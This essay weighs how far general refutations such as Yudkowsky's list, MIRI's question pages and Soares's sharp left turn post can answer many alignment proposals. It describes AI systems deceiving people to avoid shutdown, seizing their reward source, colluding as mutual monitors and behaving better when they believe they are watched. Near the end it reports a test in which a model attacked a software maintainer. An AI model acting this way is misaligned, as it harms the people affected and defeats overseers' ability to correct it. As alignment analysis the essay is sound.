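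Two well-known researchers responded within days. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, said this was the wrong way to frame the issue and that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it a simplified version of his own proposal to build objectives and guardrails into the design of AI systems. Neither response showed that the idea fails. Li rejected the goal of making people dependent, and LeCun partly agreed with Hinton.

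A stranger who suggested maternal instincts by email would probably have got no answer. One reason to treat Hinton differently is that he knows a great deal about neural networks, so his ideas may be more likely to contain something useful. But Yudkowsky complained that expertise doesn't stop prestigious people from coming up with solutions to alignment in 15 seconds. Hinton's record seems a good reason to read his suggestion carefully, but a weaker reason to assume it will work.

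Hinton's audience is a better reason to reply. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) covered his speech for *Fortune*, whose readers mostly don't follow alignment forums. A critic can write for those readers without persuading Hinton. The tone of the reply matters too. Christiano warned in his comment on Yudkowsky's page that condescension does particular harm when the other person has much more academic credibility than the people working on alignment.

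Experts have a further reason to respond to a proposal if somebody plans to use it. Cryptographers examine ciphers in large public systems even when they don't expect them to be good. Schneier (2015), in *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*, highlighted an attack on a home-made algorithm in a protocol for smart electricity grids. The researchers needed only 13 queries to recover the key, and a more sophisticated attack needed four. Ignoring that algorithm would have left its users exposed. If a company planned to rely on maternal instincts to control a powerful AI system, alignment researchers would have to take the idea seriously, whoever had suggested it.

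Replying to famous people still leaves less time for everyone else. In the seven hours that a full reply to Hinton might take, an expert could skim 28 strangers' proposals. Using the invented figures above, and assuming the skims missed nothing, those proposals would together save researchers 14 hours on average. The reply would have to do its readers at least that much good.

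## How can one list of failure modes answer many proposals?

A researcher who is tired of refuting the same idea can publish one refutation and link people to it. The refutation can also cover ideas the researcher has never heard of, if they depend on the same mistaken premise.

### Attacking a shared premise

Proposals to rely on an off switch or on trial and error both assume that people can step in after an AI starts to misbehave. A critic who shows that this is false for a sufficiently capable AI refutes both proposals for such an AI. The same argument refutes a plan to keep the AI in a data centre with explosives in the basement, even if the critic has never heard of that plan.

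As with Temple's "buns have gluten", the critic still has to check that each proposal relies on the premise. Someone who suggests trial and error might mean that developers should make all their mistakes on systems too weak to resist. That plan relies on the lessons from weak systems holding for strong ones, not on anyone overpowering a superintelligence, so the critic has to argue that the lessons won't hold.

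Reusing an argument also concentrates the risk of error. Suppose each of a critic's arguments has an 80 per cent chance of being right. If the critic refutes a hundred proposals with a separate, independent argument for each, about twenty of the refutations will be wrong. If one argument covers all hundred, there is a 20 per cent chance that every refutation is wrong. Using three independent arguments against each proposal would reduce the chance that all three are wrong to 0.8 per cent. However, arguments by the same person often share assumptions, so the real figure would be higher.

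### *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, has 43 numbered items. The first nine explain why he thinks people have to solve alignment quickly and on the first attempt. The next 27 cover technical difficulties, and the last seven are about the people working on the problem.

In the preamble he says he "several times failed to write up a well-organized list" because readers wanted different points addressed first, and some were loudly upset if theirs came later. He settled for a "poorly organized list of individual rants".

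No single order would have suited everyone, because a reader who trusts off switches needs a different item first from one who trusts training data that shows kindness. Since the items are numbered, a critic can send each proposer straight to the relevant one. Yudkowsky tells readers to find another introduction if they don't already know about orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Orthogonality is the idea that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

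Yudkowsky would count an AI as a success if it carried out some enormous, useful task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. ARC, by contrast, rejected ELK strategies for any failure it could imagine. Yudkowsky's standard is much easier for a proposal to meet, so he has to show that proposals would probably fail, which is harder than showing that they might. He thinks alignment is possible in principle, and says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

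### Items 5 and 6: a weak system doesn't stop other developers

In item 5, Yudkowsky argues that developers can't solve the problem by building only a system too weak to be dangerous, because others will later be able to build a stronger one, and one of them will. He says that if people just wanted an object that does nothing dangerous, they could use a sponge.

In item 6 he concludes that somebody has to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", a task large enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be. He also tests other people's schemes by asking whether they could align an AI capable of it. He says many clever-sounding proposals fail because the AI would be too weak for the task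 or too hard to align.

These items concern whether a safe system is enough, so a critic can use them to refute a proposal without showing that the proposer's own AI would hurt anyone.

### Item 10: safe training has to carry over to dangerous use

Developers can't train an AI by letting it do something lethal, seeing whether it kills them, and raising its loss if it does. They have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. Researchers use the term "distributional shift" for a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used. Yudkowsky thinks the shift from safe to dangerous conditions is large, and that this point alone is "sufficient to kill a lot of naive proposals".

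Ordinary testing doesn't solve this problem, because testers can't safely sample the situation in which the AI really could overpower them. If they see no failures in a million randomly chosen situations, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million, since (1 − 0.000003)^1,000,000 is about 0.05, but only for situations of the kind they sampled.

### Item 16: training on a goal need not instil it

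Suppose developers have found a loss function that measures exactly what they want. Yudkowsky argues in item 16 that training an AI hard on that loss still wouldn't make it pursue the same thing in new circumstances. Training keeps whatever lowers the loss, and the first thing that does so may be a different goal that happens to give the same results during training.

Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, but it gave them desires for things like sex rather than a desire to pass on genes. For most of history the two kinds of desire would have led to much the same behaviour, but contraception now lets people have sex without having children. Yudkowsky calls this the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence, so he relies on one example and what he describes as deep theoretical reasons.

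He says the item is enough "to trash entire categories of naive alignment proposals", those that assume an AI trained on a simple concept will aim at exactly that concept.

### Item 18: a reward is not proof of good conduct

Item 18 would still be a problem if developers solved item 16. When people reward an AI for what they think is good behaviour, the reward depends on both the behaviour and their beliefs about it. An AI can therefore earn the reward by behaving well, by deceiving them, or by replacing them with another source of reward.

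Suppose raters approve of 95 per cent of honest answers and 98 per cent of answers that tell them what they already believe. They reject some honest answers because they mistake a correct answer for a wrong one. Training on approval then favours answers that tell raters what they already believe, even though every rater is doing their best. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently powerful system to go further and seize control of whatever produces the reward.

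### Three proposals

Yudkowsky says in item 5 that proposals to use AI only for some safe-seeming task almost always have one of two problems. Either the task needs a powerful and therefore dangerous system, as stopping every rival project would, or doing it wouldn't stop a less careful developer, as with translating recipes.

The proposer could answer that they were only suggesting a rule for one company, not promising to save the world, and that governments should deal with the other developers. Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, now wants something similar. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a MIRI paper, calls for a globally coordinated halt in the race to superintelligence. In item 4, Yudkowsky had dismissed voluntary restraint as a mere delay unless hardware and software progress both came to a severe halt worldwide. If governments achieved that halt, items 5 and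 6 would no longer count against the proposal, but someone would still have to decide which tasks are harmless.

Yudkowsky expected people to propose training an AI on examples of kindness, and he opens the technical part of the list by mocking the idea of using "a dataset of agents doing nice things". *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* seriously proposes training a language model entirely on artificial text in which the AI always behaves well, even when the people in it behave badly, and then using another technique to keep the model in that AI's role. Its author calls this an obvious thing to try and sees no clear reason it couldn't work, at least for systems short of superintelligence.

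Items 10 and 16 both apply. The proposer assumes that a system trained to behave kindly will aim at kindness, even once it is powerful. MIRI's *If AIs are trained on human data...* concedes that training on human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but not by enough to help much. It compares this to asking a million monkeys with typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of the complete works of Shakespeare, which makes them astronomically more likely to succeed, though they will still fail. The comparison explains MIRI's view but doesn't support it, because the behaviour that training produces isn't random, unlike the monkeys' typing. The dispute is over how much training on human text improves the odds.

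The proposer could also deny that they need to hit such a small target. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions in safe ways, not one whose long-term goals people would be happy to see "optimized extremely hard". This leaves more room for error. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of kindness might still be safe if it reliably refused to deceive or overpower anyone. The critic would then have to argue that even this more modest trait wouldn't survive the shift in item 10. Item 18 is little help to the critic here, since nobody is giving the AI rewards.

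The mechanism of rewarding an AI for human approval is easier to see in a simplified system from simonskade, in *[Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*. One part proposes text and another part, the critic, scores it. If the score is high, the system outputs the text. Otherwise, it looks for something better. A person reads the output and gives a reward based on whether the AI looks harmless, helpful and honest. simonskade says that current language models don't work this way and that the system isn't meant to be a good alignment strategy.

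Item 18 implies that a critic that learned to predict the reward perfectly would have learned what looks honest to the person giving the rewards. The rest of the system would then search for text that looks honest. Item 16 implies that the critic might instead have learned something else that matched the rewards during training.

A proposer could respond by having people judge a plan before the AI carries it out. The AI then can't raise its score by taking control of the raters as part of the plan, because they have already given the score. It could still describe the plan misleadingly. To address that, the proposer could add better-informed raters or narrow the proposal to work that people can check.

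| Proposal | Main items | Premise in dispute | What the proposer could still answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI only for harmless tasks | 5, 6 | A safe AI is enough, whatever other developers build | Governments could stop the other developers |
| Train it on examples of kindness | 10, 16 | An AI trained to act kindly will aim at kindness, even once it is powerful | It only has to follow instructions safely, which leaves room for error |
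| Reward it for human approval | 16, 18 | Approval shows that the AI behaved well, and the AI will learn to want what people approve of | People can judge plans in advance, or use the AI only for work they can check |

The listed failure modes count most against someone who claims to have solved alignment. All three proposers can instead make a narrower claim, and the critic then needs a new argument against it.

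### Question-and-answer collections

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each chapter ends with a QR code that links to a page of further answers, according to a library catalogue. Readers look up their own objection, and can submit a question if it isn't there. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Introduction* that the pages aren't designed to be read from end to end.

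This largely avoids the ordering problem that Yudkowsky had with *AGI Ruin*. A reader who asks "Won't we just muddle through, like always?" finds that question with a one-line answer, that early errors wouldn't leave survivors, and a link to more detail. MIRI also gives a reading time for each answer. The times for ten of the answers on the chapter about AI companies' plans range from one to eight minutes and total 33 minutes.

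The drawback of a question-and-answer collection is that the author has to repeat points or send readers to another page, while a list like *AGI Ruin* can make each point once. For example, MIRI answers the hope that training on human data will help by arguing that caring about people in exactly the right way is a narrow target. It makes the same argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which responds to a different hope.

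MIRI also applies its general arguments to particular people's plans. Elon Musk wants to make AI "truth-seeking", and Yann LeCun wants to build in guardrails. MIRI's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* gives both much the same answer, that nobody knows how to make an AI care about a chosen thing, so it makes little difference whether that thing is truth or obedience. In response to Musk, it adds that an AI that cared about truth above all else would still be lethal, because happy, free people aren't an efficient way to discover truths. LeCun's presentation gave so few details that MIRI found it hard to criticise specifically. A general argument is useful against a plan like that because the critic doesn't need to guess the details.

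MIRI argues against Musk's plan by pointing out that his company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" after its developers told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The episode shows that the developers couldn't predict how a chatbot would respond to an instruction, but it is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want.

A long collection of answers can still leave a disputed premise unsettled. A review in Lawfare called the book's online resources extensive but its central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

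Standard answers also can't adjust to the reader. When AISafety.info asked for feedback in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, one visitor said the section for newcomers meant close to nothing to someone new to AI. The section mentioned "increasingly capable" systems, and the visitor wanted to know what the systems could do. The team replied that it had to choose between leaving gaps, writing too much and covering too little.

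*AGI Ruin* has needed rewriting for the same reason. MIRI's later edition drops the original preamble, explains orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and mostly replaces "pivotal act" with the gentler "pivotal use". A reader who found the original too long and poorly organised wrote *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*. A commenter rewrote parts of the summary for a general audience and wanted to cut the section on pivotal acts, which they thought wildly inappropriate for technology executives or generals. The summary kept the section but dropped the example of burning GPUs. It also reduces item 16 to one sentence about "outer" and "inner" optimization, which a newcomer could read in a few seconds but would need someone to explain.

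A good compromise may be to write a short personal answer and link to a longer standard one. *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*, a discussion where people could ask anything without doing research first, recommended this to people answering. Under its rules, a direct answer was generally preferable to a link, but a link to a good explanation was better than no reply.

Some collections cover a single technical approach. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* is a set of questions and answers about systems that combine reinforcement learning with a search for good plans. An imagined reader asks whether the worry is about a genie that grants wishes too literally. The reply is that it is, but that the system might also learn a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. These problems are close to items 18 and 16. Because the text covers only one family of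 methods, a critic can see fairly quickly whether it applies to a new proposal.

### Barrier theorems

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems need, have proved that whole families of methods can't settle whether P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but not find quickly. 新智元's Chinese-language article *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) lists three of these results, known as barriers, from 1975, 1994 and 2008.

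The 1975 barrier uses imaginary devices called oracles, which answer one kind of question instantly. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described an oracle *A* that makes P and NP the same for computers that can consult it, and another, *B*, that makes them different. Many classic proofs work by having one program simulate another, and they remain valid if every program can consult the same oracle. If someone used only steps of this kind to prove that P ≠ NP, the same steps would prove that P ≠ NP for computers that consult *A*. But P and NP are the same for those computers, so the proof must contain a mistake. A proof of this kind that P = NP would fail on *B* in the same way.

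A complexity theorist can therefore reject such a proof without finding the faulty line, just by seeing that every step would still be valid with an oracle. Landau's students, by contrast, had to find the first mistake in every attempted proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The other two barriers rule out more methods. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that if most known techniques for proving that problems need large circuits could prove P ≠ NP, they would also break pseudorandom generators, which are programs whose output looks random. This barrier depends on the assumption that secure generators exist, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the 1975 barrier to methods that add certain algebraic techniques.

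The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow has suggested another general test, according to 新智元. Anyone who hopes to prove P ≠ NP should first prove that no algorithm can solve SAT, the problem of whether a logical formula can be made true, in time that grows only with the square of the formula's length. This easier claim follows from P ≠ NP, so a person who can't prove it is unlikely to have proved P ≠ NP. Fortnow added that they wouldn't manage to prove the easier claim either. Yudkowsky similarly advises people with a broad new approach to show how it solves one subproblem.

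A barrier shows which methods to abandon and what a better one must be able to do, but it doesn't show that the goal is out of reach. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded as a warm-up since the late 1970s. OpenAI released another proof later the same day (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). P versus NP itself was still publicly unsolved on 28 November, despite rumours of unpublished breakthroughs (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish*).

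The items in *AGI Ruin* aren't barriers in this sense. A critic can't prove that a proposal belongs to the class an item covers, because "dangerous" and "aligned" have no agreed mathematical definitions. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues about training on feedback comes closer, but a proposer can escape it by not claiming certainty. Someone who claims to have proved P ≠ NP doesn't have that option, because a proof has to establish its conclusion with certainty.

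### When does a list save time?

In the invented example of what a refutation might cost, an expert needed 7.25 hours to refute one proposal completely. Suppose the expert spends *F* = 100 hours writing a general list. For each new proposal, the expert then spends *u* = 0.5 hours finding the right item and checking that it applies. After *n* proposals the list has cost *F* + *un* hours, and separate replies would have cost 7.25*n*. The two are equal when

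*n* = 100 ÷ (7.25 − 0.5) ≈ 14.8,

so the list saves time from the fifteenth proposal.

No list covers every proposal. If this one covers a fraction *c* of them, the expert still has to write a full reply to each of the others, after spending half an hour finding that the list doesn't apply. The list then breaks even after *F* ÷ (7.25*c* − *u*) proposals. With *c* = 0.9, that is 100 ÷ 6.025 ≈ 16.6, which rounds up to 17.

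| Proposals | Separate replies (hours) | List that covers all of them (hours) | List that covers 90% (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73 | 105 | 112 |
| 15 | 109 | 108 | 118 |
| 17 | 123 | 109 | 121 |
| 100 | 725 | 150 | 223 |
| 1,000 | 7,250 | 600 | 1,325 |

Incomplete coverage barely changes the break-even point, but it matters a great deal when there are many proposals. At 1,000 proposals, the expert spends 725 of the 1,325 hours on the 10% of proposals that the list doesn't cover, so writing more items would be well worth it.

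The half hour may be too optimistic, because each of the three proposers above could still say a lot in reply. If a proposer responds to the item with two patches that take 1.5 hours each, every use of the list takes 3.5 hours instead of 0.5. A list that covers everything then breaks even at 100 ÷ (7.25 − 3.5) ≈ 26.7, or 27 proposals.

The calculation also assumes that the expert would otherwise have written full replies. An expert who would have skimmed each proposal for 15 minutes and said nothing spends half an hour on each when using the list, which leaves less time for research. In return, the proposers get answers they wouldn't have had, and other readers may learn from them.

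Real lists can take more than 100 hours to write. Cotra alone spent roughly that long on ARC's report. Yudkowsky's failed attempts should count towards the time spent on *AGI Ruin*, but nobody has published a figure for them. MIRI credits its book's online resources to a "herculean effort" by its communications team. Revisions also take time, and with the figures above, every 20 hours of rewriting raises the break-even point by about three proposals.

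AISafety.info's costs are easier to estimate. It had received about $100,000 in grants for writing fellowships by the time of *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, when it had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft. That is about $360 per published answer, not counting volunteers' time. At an invented rate of $50 an hour, the grants would have paid for 2,000 hours of an expert's time. To save that much time, the site would have to replace about 300 full replies at 6.75 hours each. A public website can easily have 300 readers, but only a minority of them would have written to an expert, and fewer still would have received a seven-hour reply.

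But experts can share a list. If ten experts each receive two flawed proposals a year, each will take more than seven years to receive 15. Together they receive 20 a year, so a list that covers all the proposals and that they all use saves time within the first year.

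## Do general objections survive replies from the people they criticise?

A general objection saves the most time when the critic hasn't studied a proposal closely, but that is also when the critic is most likely to misunderstand it. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022, a month after *AGI Ruin*), Nate Soares of MIRI applied a single objection to about a dozen research plans. Many of the researchers he named replied in the comments.

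### The sharp left turn

Soares had described the objection in an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicts that some team will eventually train an AI whose abilities carry over to subjects far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the whole world. He expects that its good behaviour won't carry over, and he calls this the sharp left turn.

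His example is a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in many video games and simulated worlds. The AI pursues objectives that its operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answers moral questions as well as it answers others. OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities increase rapidly. Its training still stops it from convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, but no longer makes it accept shutdown, and it becomes willing to deceive people to stay on.

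Soares expects this difference because accurate thinking helps with almost any task, which means that many kinds of training reinforce it. Yudkowsky argues similarly in *AGI Ruin* that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but may never reveal a wrong goal. A more capable system is also more likely to act on its reasons for avoiding shutdown.

Soares compares alignment to mastering a new scientific field, which people have done many times, and he doesn't think it is extraordinarily difficult. He mainly complains that hardly anyone works on the part he considers hardest. He also admits that he is summarising his central point "instead of arguing for it".

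### One objection, a dozen plans

One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares compares this with what he considers an easier task: building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice, whereas defining truthfulness requires deciding what counts as manipulation and what an honest speaker may leave out. Developers could train an AI to make diamonds in many settings, but Soares expects it to do something else after the sharp left turn. He argues that if developers can't solve this easier problem, they can't keep an AI truthful either.

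He makes the same objection to ARC's work on ELK, the problem of training a reporter to say truthfully what an AI knows. The AI might gain abilities outside training, as people gained many of theirs from culture rather than genes, and training might then be too slow to correct it. The reporter might also become unable to understand the AI's concepts. If the reporter grew capable enough to keep up, developers would have to keep it honest through a sharp left turn of its own.

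| Plan, and the researcher Soares links it to | Soares's objection |
|---|---|
| Divide the work among narrow AI services that have no long-term goals (Eric Drexler) | Either the services are too weak to matter or one of them contains the whole problem |
| Find a training method that makes AI both capable and aligned, then publish it (Evan Hubinger) | This assumes a solution to the hard problem and adds more steps |
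| Train hard on a perfect measure of what people want (Vivek Hebbar) | This assumes that all the AI's abilities come from the training |
| Learn to understand what happens inside AI systems (Neel Nanda) | This is worth doing, but solves the problem only if it succeeds wildly |
| Persuade AI companies or governments to cooperate (Andrew Critch) | They won't, and officials can't tell real solutions from bad ones |
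| Find a common mathematical form for concepts and use it to understand an AI's (John Wentworth) | This does address the problem, though it probably won't work |

Soares mostly says that these plans don't address the sharp left turn, which is a weaker claim than saying they are useless. He endorses several of them and calls everyone he criticises commendable.

He wrote most of the post as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding them in important ways. He had shown a few of the conversations to the researchers concerned, but this delayed publication, so he didn't ask most of the researchers for feedback. Skipping this step saved him time, but the researchers then had to correct his descriptions.

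### What the researchers said

Soares criticised the truthful-AI paper for not solving the central problems of alignment, which it didn't attempt to do. The alignment appendix's main author replied that truthfulness was never a plan for solving those problems, but agreed with Soares about the difficulties. The appendix itself predicts that work on truthfulness will meet many of the difficulties that alignment researchers have already identified.

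People who knew ELK well disagreed about whether Soares's general objection applied to it. An ARC researcher wrote that Soares had described ELK inaccurately. ARC doesn't expect to catch deception by asking an AI whether it is being deceptive, because the AI might not know. It hopes to get truthful answers to a narrow set of questions that are enough to judge whether an action would turn out well. The researcher added that ELK wasn't intended to solve the sharp left turn. Another participant thought the objection did apply to ELK if the turn stopped a reporter from generalising from questions people can answer to questions they can't.

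Stuart Armstrong's company was training image classifiers on faces whose expressions always matched the words written on them. When then shown a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, the classifier should detect that the labels might refer to either the face or the word. Soares summarised this as getting the AI to ask for labels on ambiguous data. Armstrong replied that he had repeatedly tried to play down the asking. He said the important part was that the AI could generate ways of extending its goal to new situations, including some that people would survive. Developers would then need a way to choose among them.

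Soares built the passage about Armstrong from real quotations, but Armstrong still thought Soares had missed the point. Another commenter considered quotation the minimum, and would have been embarrassed to publish a criticism of imaginary paraphrases. This commenter argued that a critic may have a mistaken picture of an author but can still be careful about what the author wrote.

Rohin Shah accepted most of Soares's description but rejected the premise. He agreed that his preferred approaches don't engage much with the sharp left turn, and said this was because he thinks it is unlikely. He wanted to know whether he was wrong, but had struggled to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky were so confident. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20 per cent. He said he was worried for the same reasons as Soares but considered many other outcomes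 plausible.

Other readers were glad that Soares had tried. One praised him for engaging seriously with so many other people's research, and thought this was rare in the field. Another said that if researchers never criticised each other's plans, many could waste years with nothing to make them reconsider.

The misdescriptions are faults in Soares's post rather than in the objection, since a plan can ignore the sharp left turn even if he got the plan's details wrong. Shah's reply matters more because a researcher who thinks the turn unlikely can reasonably work on something else. Applying the objection to a dozen plans is no evidence that the turn will happen.

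### Is the objection too vague to answer?

In a long comment on the post, Christiano mainly complained that it was vague. Researchers at ARC write down particular ways an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations. The AI might have a model of cause and effect that holds everywhere, or reason in long chains from true premises, or keep learning by trial and error after its release. They then ask whether a given alignment method would still work in each case. Christiano had found problems this way, but no fatal ones. He wanted Soares to describe a way of thinking that would defeat ELK, or to explain why the unknown cases should be so much worse than the known ones.

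He conceded that Soares could reasonably call ARC's hopes for solving ELK too vague to engage with, and said this was much like his own complaint about Soares.

Wentworth replied that finding a concrete version of a problem may be the hardest part. Researchers often sense that many plans fail for a similar reason before they can state it. He thought they should mostly ignore plans that don't address this reason, but occasionally check one.

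Christiano answered that "concrete" means being able to give examples of the difficulty and show how it defeats particular plans, and that this needn't be formal. He agreed that researchers should look for what many failures have in common, but said that nobody had found the sharp left turn that way. In his view, existing plans fail for simpler reasons, and he knew of none that survived those and then failed because of a sharp left turn.

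Christiano compared the dispute to one about secure communication. A cryptographer wants to prevent attacks in which someone secretly relays messages between two people. A sceptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that working on known attacks distracts from unknown ones. Christiano thought that people who are good at security spend most of their time on concrete risks.

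Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about Hibbard's proposal, but here the objection is vague, so whenever ARC finds that its method works in one case, Soares can say he meant another. Christiano's request seems fair, and meeting it would help Soares persuade people like Shah. But meeting it can't be a requirement for taking a danger seriously, since an AI more capable than its designers might do something they can't describe beforehand.

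### Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky

Christiano also replied to *AGI Ruin* itself. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, and most of the disagreements are "stated without argument". He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently taking control from people. He also doubts that developers could build any reward that they would be happy for an arbitrarily intelligent system to maximise. He mainly objects to how certain Yudkowsky is, and to how little Yudkowsky thinks people can learn in advance.

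In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. His 2022 objections are therefore not a current forecast of safety.

Many of the best replies to Christiano come from *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, by Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose research MIRI has supported. Kosoy mostly criticises Christiano but also disagrees with Yudkowsky in several places.

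Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right the first time failure would be fatal, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn much from experiments before then. He says Yudkowsky confuses the two. Kosoy replies that experiments are most valuable when researchers have a theory for interpreting them, and that no such theory exists for today's AI. Yudkowsky commented under the review that theory won't be enough either. He doesn't think anyone can solve the problem by adjusting systems weak enough to be safe and hoping the results carry over, so he wants people to stop and increase human intelligence first.

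**Gradual progress.** Christiano expects developers to keep training AI as it gradually becomes more capable, so he sees no reason for one drastic shift from weak systems to strong ones. Kosoy offers a model in which progress is smooth at first and then abruptly speeds up. An AI whose ability *x* speeds up its own improvement might follow d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², which gives *x* = 1 ÷ (*k*(*T* − *t*)) and grows without limit as *t* approaches *T*. In an invented example, with *t* in years, current methods give *x* = 20 ÷ (20 − *t*) and a method designed for self-improvement gives *x* = 2 ÷ (11 − *t*). The new method is worse for ten years. At year 10 both give *x* = 2, but the current methods are improving by 0.2 a year and the new one by 2 a year. If developers switch methods then, ability doesn't jump, but it grows without limit as year 11 approaches instead of year 20. The model shows that a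 sudden acceleration can follow a long record of steady progress, but not that one is likely.

**Checks and balances.** In item 35 Yudkowsky warns that AI systems set to watch each other might cooperate against people. Christiano replies that developers can train the systems to compete, for instance at finding convincing objections to each other's proposals, rather than rely on the systems' incentives. Kosoy points out that a system might compete honestly almost every time and then behave differently at a critical moment. Further training could correct this, but the damage might already be irreversible.

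Yudkowsky often criticises one way of carrying out an idea. Christiano says this doesn't refute the idea, because future researchers can choose a better way. To reject a whole research direction, a critic would have to consider the best version available and ask whether later researchers could overcome its remaining flaws. Kosoy's best answer uses Yudkowsky's argument that something rocket engineers have overlooked is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it more fuel-efficient.

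Kosoy's answer supports Yudkowsky's warning that a plan with unknown flaws is dangerous to use, but it is a poor reason to stop researching such plans. Christiano is right that someone who cites an item from the list against a research programme still has to show that no version of the programme could avoid that problem.

The short items can also be misread. Christiano reads item 11 as dismissing the hope that AI could practise small, safe tasks and later combine those skills in large projects. A commenter who agreed with almost everything else in his reply thought Yudkowsky instead meant that an AI trained on weak tasks either stays too weak to be useful or develops a general intelligence that becomes lethal when people give it the important task.

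### Evolution as evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares both rely on the example of human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but didn't make them want to. Christiano considers animal breeding a better comparison, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thinks people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. Kosoy replies that these people might learn to game the breeders' tests. Breeders would also start with friendly humans, whereas nobody has an aligned superhuman AI to start with.

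In a comment on Soares's post, Quintin Pope argued that training an AI is more like one person's learning than like human evolution. Evolution shaped the brain's learning process and reward system, and each person's values then came from using that learning process in a particular environment. Pope therefore thought researchers should look at how people's values relate to the things they found rewarding, which would also give them billions of cases to study instead of one.

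Pope gives the example of a person who grew up loving dogs. That person probably wouldn't want a future without dogs, and Pope doesn't think gaining enormous power would change this. He concluded that values can survive a large increase in ability.

One reply was that human learning also produces the kind of misalignment that worries Soares. A gay teenager in a hostile community may learn to present himself as straight until he can leave. The community has trained his behaviour without changing what he wants. The example doesn't show that AI systems will do the same, but it is awkward for Pope because it comes from human learning, the evidence he prefers.

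Pope has also argued that evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on far more of what they learned, he says, and language models can already do this. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes replies that progress also requires people to select the good ideas and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. An AI that could do this in every subject would go far beyond its training and create options that its training never covered, just as people created contraception.

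Byrnes said in his review that AI hadn't independently proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture. The AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP have since made this remark out of date, and they make it harder to argue that AI can't get far beyond what people already know. But Byrnes's argument depends on judging ideas in subjects like philosophy and military strategy, where no proof checker can help.

Pope's comparison seriously weakens item 16 of *AGI Ruin*, because evolution was its only real example of a powerful mind with unintended goals. It doesn't remove the theoretical argument that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor analogy for building AI, but he is still mostly pessimistic.

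### What current models show

Item 13 of the list says that many problems won't appear until AI is already dangerous. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that changes its behaviour to look aligned. Christiano replied that researchers could study this in advance. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), the safety lab Apollo Research reported that a current model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The finding supports Yudkowsky's worry about AI gaming its training, but it weakens his claim that people won't see such problems coming, since Apollo found an early form of this one.

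Soares wrote in 2022 that correct answers to moral questions would be little evidence that an AI was aligned. A test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 supports him. In the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, even though, when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

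Newer Claude models attacked less, which fits Christiano's view that developers can learn from failures. Their outputs also described the situation as a test more often, so part of the improvement may depend on the models treating the situation as monitored.

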